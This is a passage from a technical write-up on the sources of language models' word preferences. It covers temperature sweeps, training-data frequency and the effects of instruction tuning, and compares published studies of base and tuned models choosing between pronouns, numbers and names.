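### What a temperature sweep can rule out

A temperature sweep repeats the same choice at several temperatures. Any preference between two tokens shrinks as the temperature rises, whatever caused it, so the shrinking is not evidence that the decoding settings are responsible. The result at T = 1 with truncation off is more useful because it reflects the network's own probabilities. If "her" is already the more likely word at that setting, decoding did not create the preference.

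If a preference is strong at T = 0.1 but hard to see at T = 1, most of its visible size comes from decoding. The model may still have a small underlying lean, which a low temperature can help detect. Detecting a 52% preference at T = 1 takes roughly 2,400 answers, but at T = 0.1 it becomes a 69% preference, which takes about 30. Repeating the test on a second machine or in another number format can then help show whether the lean comes from rounding.

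If the favourite changes with temperature, the likely causes are multi-token words, alternative spellings or rounding. A temperature sweep cannot show whether a preference at T = 1 came from the training data or from tuning, because both affect the logits before decoding begins. It also does not test repeated games, in which earlier choices affect later prompts.

#### Models that reason first

For a reasoning model, temperature affects every token of the reasoning as well as the final word, so the two-word formula does not apply. Suppose a model has four lines of reasoning that differ in one token. One has a probability of 0.40 and always ends in "his", while the other three have 0.20 each and always end in "her". The model writes "her" 60% of the time at T = 1, but "his" 57% of the time at T = 0.5, because the lower temperature makes the most likely line of reasoning more probable.

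Reasoning can also make answers more predictable without any change in temperature. In Foster's task with unequal probabilities, Qwen3.8 chose the less likely letter in 14.7% of its immediate answers at T = 1. With reasoning on at the same temperature, it never did so in 3,840 answers. Foster compared different positive temperatures only for immediate answers, so the results do not show how they would affect answers given after reasoning.

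#### Models with a fixed temperature

Some companies do not let users change the temperature. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* posted an error message showing that the model rejected 0.1 and supported only the default of 1. Another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, lists GPT-5.2 with reasoning effort set to "none" as an exception that accepts both temperature and top-p.

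OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that temperature, top-p and top-k have no effect on requests to that model. A temperature sweep would appear to run without an error and produce similar results at every setting, which a researcher could mistake for an unusually stable preference.

Changing the temperature can also affect watermarking. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 carries a watermark, which might be absent when a user changes temperature, top-p or top-k from its default. A sweep of these settings might therefore compare watermarked answers with unwatermarked ones. The notes do not explain how the watermark works, but some watermarks alter the choice of tokens.

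When the temperature is fixed, a researcher can still count answers to measure the preference users encounter. But as Foster notes, providers do not disclose all their sampler settings, so the researcher cannot use the count to separate the network's own preference from the effect of any hidden truncation.

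## Checking word frequency in the training data

If a preference remains at a temperature of 1 with truncation off, the next thing to check is the training data. Stated exactly, the frequency hypothesis says that the log-odds of a word pair follow the logarithm of the ratio of the two words' counts in the training text:

log-odds of A against B = α + β × log(count of A / count of B)

If α is 0 and β is 1, the model reproduces the proportions in its training data, so a word that is three times as common as the other gets a probability of 75%. If β is between 0 and 1, the counts still affect the probabilities, but less strongly. If β is 0, the counts have no effect.

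Zhao, Wallace and colleagues described a version of this effect in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021). They found that GPT-3 tended to give answers common in its pretraining data, and called this common token bias. To correct for it, they gave the model the same prompt with a meaningless input such as "N/A", then rescaled the probabilities so that the possible answers were equally likely for that input.

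### Raw counts and counts in context

Because pretraining fits proportions separately for each context, a count over a whole corpus can mislead. For a context c, Bayes' rule gives

log [P(her | c) / P(his | c)] = log [P(her) / P(his)] + log [P(c | her) / P(c | his)]

The first term on the right is the raw frequency ratio. The second measures how much more often the context accompanies "her" than "his", and it can outweigh the first. If "his" is 1.6 times as common overall, but a context accompanies "her" at three times the rate it accompanies "his", the sum is −0.47 + 1.10 = 0.63, and "her" has a probability of 65% in that context.

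After "his or", for example, the next word is almost always "her", however common "his" is elsewhere. Spelling also depends on the surrounding words. *Spelling convention sensitivity in neural language models* (2023) found that two large collections of web text, C4 and OpenWebText, lean heavily towards American spellings. But writers tend to stick to one convention, so "colour" is much more likely after "organise" than its overall frequency suggests.

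*Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (2024) measured both kinds of frequency in the Pile, an open training corpus. About 66% of the words in it appear alongside "he" at least once, compared with 44% for "she". Part of the gap may come from Spanish text, in which "he" is a verb form. After adjusting for how common each pronoun is, the study scored how strongly each word is associated with one or the other. The median score was −0.13, which leans only slightly male.

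For a prompt as unusual as the naming game's, it is hard to know which contexts to count.

### A worked example with pronouns

*BeanCounter* (2024) is an open dataset of business text taken from company filings. Of the filings with gendered pronouns, 48.51% contain "he", "him", "his" or "himself", and 29.81% contain "she", "her", "hers" or "herself". The logarithm of 29.81 / 48.51 is −0.49. With α = 0 and β = 1, a model trained only on these filings would produce the female form 38% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 27% at 0.5.

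This prediction is rough because the figures are shares of documents containing each word. A filing that uses "his" once counts as much as one that uses it fifty times.

Counting the words themselves would raise a different problem, because "her" corresponds to both "his" (as in "her book") and "him" (as in "I saw her"). If 40% of the uses of "her" correspond to "him", leaving them out lowers the log ratio of "her" to "his" by 0.51, which is more than the whole imbalance in the example. A search can also match strings that are not pronouns. *MISGENDERED* (2023) found this for rarer pronouns such as "e" and "co" in C4 and the Pile.

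The prediction can reverse depending on which text is counted. According to *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026), female nouns and pronouns are more common than male ones in Dolci-Instruct-SFT, an open instruction-tuning dataset. Someone who counted only those tuning examples would probably predict "her" instead of the "his" they would predict from the company filings alone.

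### Running the test

A direct test needs a model with published training data, such as the OLMo models from the research institute Ai2. Researchers have already built tools to search this data quickly. He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, needed 20 hours to count 100 names in Ai2's Dolma corpus with an ordinary text search, and 20 minutes with a compressed index.

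The search tool infini-gram counts how often a string occurs in a corpus and can combine strings with AND and OR. Its *API Endpoint* page lists indexes for the OLMo 2 training data (about 4.6 trillion tokens), Dolma v1.7 (2.6 trillion) and the Pile (383 billion). Searches are case-sensitive, so *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) adds the counts for each phrase's lower-case and sentence-initial forms. The paper also notes that Dolma v1.7 only approximates the data behind OLMo 2. He et al. used the same approximation.

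One word pair cannot test the hypothesis, because any number of things could explain a single preference. A researcher would need a few hundred pairs whose count ratios range from nearly even to very lopsided. In each pair, A can be the alphabetically earlier word, so that the result does not influence which word is A. The next step is to read the log-odds from the base model with the words in both orders, and fit

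L = α + βx + γt + δo + error

Here L is the measured log-odds of A against B, x is the log count ratio, t is the number of tokens in A minus the number in B, and o is 1 when A comes first and −1 when it comes second. The coefficient δ measures any effect of this order.

The token term adjusts for the lower probabilities of words with several tokens. But tokenisers tend to give common words a single token, so the effects of token count and frequency are hard to separate in a regression. Using only single-token words avoids this problem.

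With 200 pairs, the 95% margin of error for β is about 0.14 if the log count ratios and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1. That is small enough to tell a slope of 1 from a slope of 0.5. More phrasings of the same 200 pairs would reduce the noise in each measurement but would not add new words.

A second regression can add the ratio of the two words' counts in contexts similar to the prompt. If β then falls close to zero while the new coefficient is clearly positive, the context matters more than the overall count. In many of these contexts, one or both words will be rare or absent. Zero has no logarithm, so one remedy is to add 0.5 to each count.

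### When the training data is secret

The developers of the four models in Flint et al.'s naming game have not published their full training data, so outsiders can only count words in a substitute. One possible substitute is the January 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. infini-gram-mini's *API Endpoint* page lists an index of about 3 billion documents from that release. He et al. likewise used Dolma as a substitute when they tested Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5.

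A web archive is only the raw material. Developers filter it, remove duplicates, repeat sources they value and add other text, including text written by models. If V is the variance of the true log count ratios and E the variance of the errors in the substitute, and the errors are unrelated to the true ratios, the regression gives on average

measured slope = β × V / (V + E)

If E is a quarter of V, a true slope of 1 is estimated as 0.8. If the substitute corpus is poor enough, the estimated slope approaches zero, and the researcher cannot tell whether the hypothesis is wrong or the corpus is unsuitable.

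Inferring which word is more common in the training data from a substitute corpus is safer when the difference is large, because the same word will be more common in most corpora. When the two frequencies are close, two reasonable substitutes could give opposite results.

### Evidence for an effect of the data

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms with the same meaning and counted both forms in six pretraining corpora. For pairs that differ in spelling, the American share ranged from 73% in Wikipedia to 87% in a collection of books. For pairs of different words, it ranged from 61% to 75%.

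They then tested ten versions of five models on pairs of sentences that differed only in the regional form. The British sentence was harder for all ten versions to predict, even when both sentences had the same number of tokens. Matching the token counts matters because British vocabulary took 13% to 19% more tokens than American vocabulary in the nine tokenisers they examined.

The result fits the frequency hypothesis, but every corpus and every model favored the same word. A stricter test would check whether the models' preference is weaker for pairs with closer counts, such as "catalog" and "catalogue".

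The models' word choices also depended on the prompt. GPT-4o wrote mostly American English in 79% of its answers to encyclopaedic questions when asked to answer in English, and in 45% when asked for British English. The training data was the same in both cases, so its overall word counts cannot explain the difference.

#### The order of words in a phrase

"Bread and butter" is far more common than "butter and bread", though both are grammatical. Houghton, Sagae and Morgan (2025), in *The Role of Abstract Representations and Observed Preferences*, used 594 such phrases to study whether models' preferences reflect how often each order occurs or more general habits, such as putting short words first. They tested eight models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3 70B. For each phrase, they calculated the log-odds of the two orders after the words "Next item:" and regressed them on the share of each order in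 Google's n-gram counts and a score for the general habits.

The observed share had a clear effect in all eight models, with coefficients from 3.07 to 5.64. The score for general habits had no detectable effect in any of them. In seven of the eight, the observed share had a larger effect for common phrases than for rare ones.

The predictor here is a proportion, so the coefficient is not the β defined above, but one can compare the two. With a coefficient of 5 and no other effects, an order that makes up 75% of the uses gets a probability of 78%, and one that makes up 95% gets 90%. On average, the models in this study therefore came close to matching the proportions, though they favored the most dominant orders somewhat less strongly than the corpus did. The counts came from Google's corpus instead of the models' own training data, which probably added error.

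Houghton and colleagues also found that a faulty copy of a model can give misleading results. A compressed version of Llama 2 13B overwhelmingly preferred "schools and synagogues" to "synagogues and schools" and slightly preferred "error and trial" to "trial and error". When asked to describe a dream house, it repeated "a big, old house" endlessly. The full model had the usual preference for "trial and error", so the researchers excluded the compressed version.

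A word count may predict which word a model favours without predicting how strongly. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models*, tested six models on 75 pairs of concepts in eight languages. In English, the models favoured the more common order 72% to 82% of the time, but their probabilities for individual phrases differed from the corpus proportions by an average of 16 to 23 percentage points.

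The preferred order also depended on the language. Qwen3-4B favoured the equivalent of "men and women" in several languages but the reverse in Turkish. This difference could come from separate statistics for each language, but not from a general tendency to put men first.

#### Names in the OLMo data

In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products in the 7.4 trillion tokens of published data used for OLMo 3. They asked two OLMo models which of two items was more popular, ranked the items by the answers, and compared this ranking with the ranking by number of mentions. The rank correlation averaged 0.74 for the smaller model and 0.80 for the larger one, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

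Those figures are probably higher than they would be for a typical set of names. The researchers chose the 200 rarest and 200 most common of each type, so a model could score well by telling the two groups apart. Within the common group, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.51, and within the rare group they were 0.28 and 0.31. Frequency is also a sensible clue when judging popularity, but not when choosing between "her" and "his".

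He and colleagues found that OLMo 2 was more likely to accept that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona than the same fact with the names swapped. Across four types of relationship, the model recognised facts more readily when the more common name came first. When both names occurred more than 100,000 times, the order made no significant difference. "Her" and "his" are both far more common than that, though accepting a fact is a different task from choosing a word.

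#### Retraining on altered text

The studies above show only that counts and preferences are correlated. Researchers can test cause and effect by changing the text and retraining the model. Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) did this in *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, using small models trained on about 88 million words.

English allows both "I gave the dog a bone" and "I gave a bone to the dog", and people tend to put the shorter item first. The researchers tested whether the model does the same by correlating the relative length of the recipient with the model's preference for putting the recipient first. A negative correlation means the model prefers the shorter item first.

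| Training text | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | −0.43 |
| Every such sentence in both orders | −0.33 |
| All such sentences removed | −0.24 |
| Similar sentence patterns removed as well | −0.22 |
| Every such sentence in the opposite order | 0.03 |

Changing the sentences changed the preference, so the data has a causal effect. But about half of the correlation remained when the model was trained on almost no sentences of this kind. To find the source of the rest, the researchers rearranged the other sentences in the training text. Models trained on text that always put short phrases first preferred the shorter item first, and this preference weakened or reversed when the text put longer phrases first.

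Counting only the exact choice in question can therefore miss much of the relevant evidence. The models were tiny by current standards, though, and sentence order may depend more on general patterns than a choice between two pronouns does. An equivalent experiment for {her, his} would balance the two words in the training text and measure how much of the preference remained.

### Names that win despite the counts

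The comparisons of first names by Blumer and colleagues are awkward for a simple frequency account. The researchers checked how often a model chose the name that was more common in the 2020 US census, and the name that was more popular for babies born in particular years:

| More common name by | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 Mini | Qwen 3.5 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
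| Whole population, 2020 | 52% | 49% | 51% | 45% | 50% |
| Babies, 2020 | 72% | 75% | 65% | 67% | 75% |
| Babies, 2000 | 69% | 71% | 62% | 63% | 70% |
| Babies, 1980 | 54% | 50% | 51% | 44% | 52% |
| Babies, 1960 | 40% | 34% | 42% | 34% | 37% |

How common a name was in the whole population made almost no difference. A name was more likely to be chosen if it was popular among recent babies, and less likely if it was popular in 1960.

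A name's census count can differ from its frequency in the text a model learns from, though, because the census counts people. A name shared by many living people may appear in few documents, while a rare name can appear on thousands of pages because of one famous person. The comparisons also left out rare names, which excluded the largest differences in frequency.

Counting how often each name appears in a similar context might predict which one a model picks. Online, questions about which of two names someone prefers often come from expectant parents, who mostly discuss currently fashionable names. Counting names on pages about baby names would test this. The models may also have picked the fashionable names for their sound, since they tended to prefer names that begin with a vowel.

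The number comparisons are harder to explain by word frequency. Small numbers are generally more common in writing than large ones, yet all five models favoured the larger number, in 70% to 79% of comparisons. Round numbers are common too, but Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini each chose a multiple of 10 over another number only 37% of the time. The round-number result comes from fewer than 50 pairs.

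### Why models with similar data can disagree

If word frequency alone decided the choice, models trained on much of the same web text should usually favour the same words, and they often do. All ten versions in Nayeem and Rafiei's study favoured American forms, and all five models in the table above preferred names popular among recent babies. But this agreement is weak evidence that raw frequency is the cause, because the five models also all preferred larger numbers.

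When models favour different words, that is evidence against the idea that one shared ratio determines every model's choice, but it is weak evidence if the two words are almost equally common. If "her" is 5% more common than "his" in one developer's text and 5% less common in another's, two models that match their data perfectly will favour different words, one giving "her" a probability of about 51% and the other about 49%. Small differences in how the developers filter their text could produce that gap, and so could tuning.

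Comparing models across many pairs would be more informative. If two models' log-odds both follow the same log count ratio with a slope of 1, plus independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, how often the models disagree depends on that ratio. They will favour different words 49% of the time when the log ratio is 0.1 (one word is about 10% more common), but only about 0.3% of the time when it is 1.5 (one word is 4.5 times as common). Frequent disagreement over pairs with very unequal counts would therefore be much stronger evidence against the frequency hypothesis than frequent disagreement over close pairs.

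## Comparing base and tuned versions of the same model

When a developer publishes both a base model and its tuned version, anyone can test directly whether tuning caused a preference for one word. The two versions share their pretraining text, tokeniser and architecture, and differ in the weights that tuning changed. If the base model is neutral between "her" and "his" and the tuned version strongly favours "his", word counts in the pretraining text cannot explain the difference.

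The effect of tuning on a word pair is the change in log-odds between the base and tuned models. If the probability of "her" rises from 52% in the base model to 70% in the tuned one, its log-odds rise from 0.08 to 0.85, so tuning added 0.77. Log-odds also make it easier to see changes that look small in percentages, such as a rise from 98% to 99.5%, which adds 1.4.

Comparing a base model with its final tuned version shows the effect of tuning as a whole. To find out which stage of tuning mattered, a researcher needs the versions saved between stages, which few developers publish. Some models have no public base version. Of the four models in the opening case, Llama 3.1 70B has a public base version, but GPT-4o does not.

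### Keeping the comparison fair

A base model continues text instead of following instructions. Given only a request for a number, it may write another request instead of a number. The two versions therefore need different prompts, and the prompt can affect the preference.

*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* limits this problem by making both versions answer at the same position, so that the effect of tuning is not mixed with the effect of a different starting point. The prompt for the base models began with two worked examples, a request for an integer from 1 to 7 with the answer 4 and a request for an integer from 1 to 12 with the answer 9. The real request followed, ending in "A:". The tuned models got an ordinary chat request with "Answer: " already filled in.

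The formats still differ, since only the base models' prompts included examples. Running the tuned version on the plain-text prompt as well would show how much this difference matters. For {her, his}, the examples should use unrelated pairs, such as {cup, mug}. The answer should be the first word in one example and the second word in the other, because otherwise the base model may copy the position of the answer in the examples.

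Both versions also need the same decoding settings, preferably a temperature of 1 with truncation off, so that decoding does not exaggerate the difference between them.

Finally, both versions must give enough valid answers. Besides Mistral-7B, Ansari dropped gemma-2-2b because its tuned version gave a bare number only 2.6% of the time. In some of the remaining pairs, one version still gave valid answers more often than the other. For example, the base version of gemma-3-1b gave a valid answer 34% of the time, while its tuned version almost always did.

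### Fifteen pairs choosing a number from 1 to 30

The table lists all 15 usable pairs from *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*. The distance is the total variation distance from an even spread, and its maximum for 30 numbers is 0.967.

| Model | Distance, base | Distance, tuned | Favourite, base | Favourite, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| gemma-3-1b | 0.178 | 0.964 | 30 | 15 |
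| Qwen3-4B | 0.196 | 0.946 | 15 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.235 | 0.910 | 17 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.110 | 0.784 | 22 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.079 | 0.561 | 12 | 14 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.475 | 0.924 | 17 | 17 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.276 | 0.645 | 15 | 17 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.225 | 0.504 | 17 | 25 |
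| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.360 | 0.626 | 15 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.498 | 0.739 | 17 | 14 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |

The distance rose in every pair. The largest change was in gemma-3-4b, whose base version spread its choices fairly evenly and whose tuned version picked 17 with a probability of 0.9996. SmolLM2-1.7B changed least, and its tuned version still spread its choices more evenly than some of the base models did.

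If tuning were as likely to reduce the distance as to increase it, the probability of all 15 changes going in the same direction would be about 0.00006. That calculation treats the models as independent, but they come from only five developers, and eight of the 15 belong to Alibaba's Qwen series. Five independent results would all agree by chance one time in 16, so the evidence that the pattern holds for every developer is weaker than it would be with 15 independent models. The models are also small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

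Tuning did not give the models a common favourite. The probability of 17 rose in ten pairs and fell in five.

#### Round numbers and endpoints

Some of the habits behind these favourites, such as avoiding multiples of 10, appeared only after tuning. The base models gave multiples of 10 close to an even share of the probability: 0.99 times that share for the range 1 to 20, 1.12 times for 1 to 30 and 0.92 times for 1 to 100. The tuned models gave them 0.12, 0.06 and 0.00 times an even share. These figures are medians and exclude the first and last numbers of each range. The result for 1 to 100 is the most reliable, because 10 and 20 are the only such multiples left in the range 1 to 30.

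The tuned models also avoided other multiples of 5, but less strongly. For the range 1 to 100, the frequency of these numbers fell from 1.10 times an even share in the base models to 0.16 times in the tuned ones.

Endpoint avoidance, by contrast, was already present before tuning. Depending on the range, the typical base model chose the first or last number 30% to 60% as often as an average number in between. The typical tuned model almost never chose either. Tuning therefore created one tendency and strengthened another within the same task, a difference that total variation distances alone would not have shown.

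### What carries over to a choice between words

The method applies directly to word pairs, but the habits involving round numbers and endpoints do not, because neither "her" nor "his" is a round number and both words are endpoints in a list of two.

It is less clear whether the overall narrowing carries over to the naming game, because tuning could affect the two tasks differently. Ansari asked for a random number, so any favourite was an error. The naming game rewards matching a partner, so a player who always leans the same way may do well at it.

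When choosing among the 30 numbers, the base version of Qwen3-1.7B preferred 17 to 15. The tuned version gave 15 a probability of 0.993 and 17 a probability of 0.0004, or roughly 2,500 to one. Tuning can thus reverse a preference between two answers, at least when other answers are available.

An older study is closer to the choice at issue here because it used words. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) gave models short stories about chance events. In one, a boy reaches blindly into a bag of 17 red marbles and 99 blue ones, and the model fills in the colour he draws. Other stories used pairs such as "spruce" and "cedar". The study compared base and tuned versions of eight models, most of them from 2023 and 2024.

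The counts in each story determine the correct probabilities, and therefore the correct entropy, a measure of how spread out a choice is. For two options with probabilities p and 1 − p, the entropy in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit for an even split and 0 for a certain choice. The correct entropy averaged 0.81 bits, equivalent to a 75-to-25 split. The base models came close, with averages from 0.17 bits below this to 0.13 bits above it. After tuning, entropy fell to 47% of the correct value for colours, equivalent to a split of about 93 to 7, and to 42% for the other word pairs.

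Two differences made the comparison somewhat unfair. In the colour problems, the two valid words made up only 30% to 54% of the base models' output, compared with 54% to 100% for the tuned models. The tuned models' prompts also included an instruction to match the probabilities in the story, while the base models only continued it. That instruction should have made the tuned models' choices more spread out, so it probably didn't cause the narrowing.

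A more serious limit is that low entropy does not imply a preference for a particular word. In a story with 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, GPT-4o chose "red" with a probability of 99.7%, but it may have done so because there were more red marbles. Other models tended to choose based on whether a colour came first or second. Lovering and colleagues show that tuned models made more extreme choices between two words, but they do not show that tuning made the models favour a particular word.

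Their results also bear on the training-data explanation, because they counted how often the numbers in the stories appear in Dolma. In the colour problems, all eight base models were further from the correct probabilities when one number was much more common than the other, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.71. Among the tuned versions, the correlations ranged from −0.55 to 0.57. Tuning seems to have disrupted the pattern in most of the models.

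### One base model with several kinds of tuning

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared two sizes of the Llama 3.1 base model with four tuned versions of each. One was Meta's own, and the other three came from Tulu 3, an open tuning recipe. Of those three, one had instruction tuning only, one also had direct preference optimisation (a common method of preference alignment), and one was the finished model.

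Each version produced 1,500 random integers from 0 to 10. The base models already answered 7 most often, by a small margin, and all four tuned versions gave it far more often. Of the tuned versions, Meta's had the most uneven distribution of answers, with 7 most of the time, and the one with only instruction tuning had the least uneven. All four started from the same base weights, so the differences between them must come from how they were tuned.

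The researchers also had the models play rock-paper-scissors at a temperature of 1 with truncation off, against a program that could read their probabilities and choose the best reply. A perfectly unpredictable player would give each move a probability of one third. The base models usually gave their most likely move a probability near one half. Every tuned version was, in some rounds, more predictable than its base model was in any round. The larger base model lost 49% of its rounds, and Meta's tuned version of it lost 67%.

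The tuned versions were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, a pattern the base models did not consistently show. Tuning had changed how the models responded to earlier rounds as well as how they chose in general. A paired test of {her, his} that uses only an empty record would miss an effect like this, so the test is worth repeating with a few invented records of past play.

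#### Whole sentences instead of single words

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) measured a similar narrowing in longer answers. The base and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B each answered 200 questions about common misconceptions ten times at a temperature of 1, and Liu grouped answers whose wording overlapped heavily. All ten answers fell into one group for 1% of questions with the base version and 28.5% with the tuned version. The average number of groups per question was 9.26 for the base version and 3.58 for the tuned version.

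Many of these questions, such as what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds, have a correct answer. Part of the narrowing may come from the tuned model reliably giving that answer, which is different from favouring one of several equally good words.

The size of the effect also depended on the length limit. In a smaller test of 50 questions, the tuned model's answers all fell into one group for 32% of questions with a 40-token limit, and for 8% with a 200-token limit. Longer answers have more room to differ in wording. Other tuned models narrowed much less than Qwen3-14B, with rates of 5.5% for Llama 3.2 3B and 1.0% for Mistral-7B.

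### Whether the base model predicts the favourite

Ansari concludes that a tuned model's favourite number cannot be predicted from its base version's, as it could be if tuning only sharpened existing preferences. Only three of the 15 pairs of base and tuned models had the same favourite. Randomly reassigning the tuned favourites among the 15 models would produce about 3.5 matches on average, so knowing the base model's favourite did not help.

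Several of those base favourites had only narrow leads, though. OLMo-2-7B moved from 19 to 17, but its base version had given 19 a probability of 0.045 and 17 one of 0.038. Qwen3-1.7B is a much stronger example. Its base version gave 17 a probability of 0.178, more than five times an even share. Sharpening would have increased that probability, but tuning nearly eliminated it. Of the three models with the most uneven base versions, only Qwen3-8B kept its favourite.

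Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They compare tuning to crystallisation, in which a liquid solidifies around a small seed crystal. In their account, a base model contains many distributions of answers, which different prompts bring out, and instruction tuning makes the model settle on one of them, called the seed, whatever the prompt.

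To test this, they gave 15 tasks, such as rolling a die or naming a random prime number, to OLMo 2 7B and the Tulu 3 version of Llama 3.1 8B. They started the replies with 100 different openings, from "Bingo:" to "According to my calculations, the number is", and collected 2,000 valid answers per opening. The base models' answers varied widely with the opening. After instruction tuning, the opening made little difference, and the answers closely resembled those the base model gave after one particular opening. Later stages of tuning mostly moved probability towards answers that were already common among those base-model answers. The main exception was the task of choosing an integer from 1 to 500.

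The two studies define prediction differently. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* uses one base prompt, fixed in advance, and checks whether the base model's favourite answer under that prompt is still the favourite after tuning. Samanta and colleagues start with the instruction-tuned model and then search the 100 base distributions for the closest match. Both findings can be true of the same model. For example, the base version of OLMo-2-7B, which is in both studies, may slightly favour 19 under one prompt and resemble the tuned version under another.

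A search over 100 candidates will often find a good match by luck, and with only two words it could hardly fail, because a distribution over {her, his} is determined by a single number. If 100 openings give "her" probabilities spread evenly between 20% and 80%, any tuned model whose probability lies in that range is within about 0.3 percentage points of one of them. A researcher would therefore learn almost nothing from a seed found this way.

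The researchers also found that a seed from one model family could match the tuned model of another. This is evidence that different base models contain similar distributions, but here too they chose the seed by comparing it with the tuned model. They did not show whether anyone could identify a seed before tuning. A stricter test would choose a seed using some tasks and then check whether it predicts the tuned model's answers on others.

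The number of options also seems to matter. When Ansari used the range 1 to 10, 7 was the favourite in 11 of 16 base cases and 28 of 33 tuned ones. West and Potts also found that 7 was the most common choice before tuning. In a third task by Lovering and colleagues, models chose from short intervals containing about five numbers on average, and the base and tuned versions had the same favourite 48% of the time. Unrelated choices would have matched roughly a quarter of the time. The base model's favourite therefore helps somewhat to predict the tuned model's when there are few options.

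That trend may not extend to two words. Models may agree on 3 when choosing from five numbers, or on 7 when choosing from ten, because those numbers are neither first nor last, and a pair has no middle option. With two words, unrelated favourites would match half the time by chance. A test of 100 word pairs has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so 60 matches would be only weak evidence that the base model's favourite predicts the tuned model's.

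### Whether tuning always narrows the choice

A study of writing style seems to contradict the evidence for narrowing. Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, counted 24 features in models' essays, including headers, semicolons and phrases such as "delve into". An amplification ratio compares each feature's frequency with its frequency in a sample of training text, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. The table gives the average ratio for each of the four pairs of base and tuned models:

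| Model | Base | Tuned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | 0.46 |

No change was statistically significant, and Mahapatra concludes that tuning does not cause the distinctive style of AI writing. But the average more than doubled in three of the four pairs, and in one it rose nearly thirteenfold, so the test had very little power to detect a change.

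This is because most of the tuned OLMo model's average comes from one feature. The model used headers about 2,097 times as often as its reference text, and that ratio, divided by 24 features, contributes about 87 of the 104.60. If a t-test compares the 24 features before and after tuning, and only one of them changes, by an amount D, then the mean change and its standard error are both D / 24. The test statistic is therefore 1 however large D is, which gives a p-value of about 0.33. The study does not specify its test, but its p-value of 0.26 for OLMo is close to this result.

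The ratio is huge in large part because headers were about 800 times rarer in the reference sample used for OLMo than in the one used for the other models. Measured against the other models' sample, the same essays would have had a header ratio of about 2.6, and headers would no longer have dominated the average. Comparing the logarithms of the ratios would be a better test, since a doubling would then count equally for rare and common features.

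Treating each model as one observation would not solve the problem, because a sign test would give a p-value of 0.125 even if all four averages had risen. The Mistral comparison is also flawed because it pairs version 0.3 of the base model with version 0.2 of the tuned one.

The study also does not measure how much a model's choices vary. A model can use more headers than its training text and still vary them from one essay to the next. The results are therefore compatible with tuning having a large effect on word choice or no effect at all.

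Liu provides better evidence that tuning does not always narrow a model's output, having tested the Tulu 3 version of Llama 3.1 8B on the same 200 questions. Ten answers fell into an average of 9.46 different groups for the base model, 9.02 after instruction tuning and 9.31 for the finished model. The difference between the base and finished models was small enough to be due to chance. But West and Potts found that applying the same recipe to the same base model made its choices of single random numbers far less even. The same tuned model can therefore keep nearly all its variety when writing sentences but lose much of it when choosing from a short list.

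The result can also change when a model's earlier choices are in its context. West and Potts asked for ten random integers in one reply, and all three Tulu versions of the larger Llama model used the numbers more evenly overall than the base model did, because they avoided repeats. A random sequence of ten integers from 0 to 10 typically contains about three repeats. The base model's sequences matched this, but the tuned versions' sequences most often contained none. A model that behaved this way with a word pair would alternate between "her" and "his". It would use each word half the time, but each choice would be predictable from the one before.

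## How tuning creates or sharpens a preference

Tuning can give a model a preference that its base version lacked or turn a slight preference into a strong one. Instruction tuning does this through example answers, and preference alignment does it through ratings. For preference alignment, a short formula connects the base model's log-odds to the tuned model's.

### Tuning on example answers

Instruction tuning uses the same penalty as pretraining, so it pushes the model towards using the two words in the same proportions as its example answers. With enough training, these proportions replace the base model's preference in the contexts the examples cover. The preference can also change in other contexts, because the model uses the same weights in all of them, but no simple formula gives the size of that change.

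Tuning examples often include only one answer per prompt, which can narrow the model's choice of words. If a prompt appears only with the answer "his", the penalty for that prompt is lowest when the model gives "his" a probability of 100%. Repeated passes over a small set of examples can therefore push the probability of one word close to 100%, even when the other word was also a good answer.

Tuning examples can also introduce a habit. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced the name "Elias" and the lighthouse, which both recur in AI-written stories, to 3,053 stories in one open model's tuning data. Gemma models tend to use the name "Elara" instead. Different names in each developer's tuning examples would explain this, though the Gemma habit could have another source.

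### Tuning on ratings

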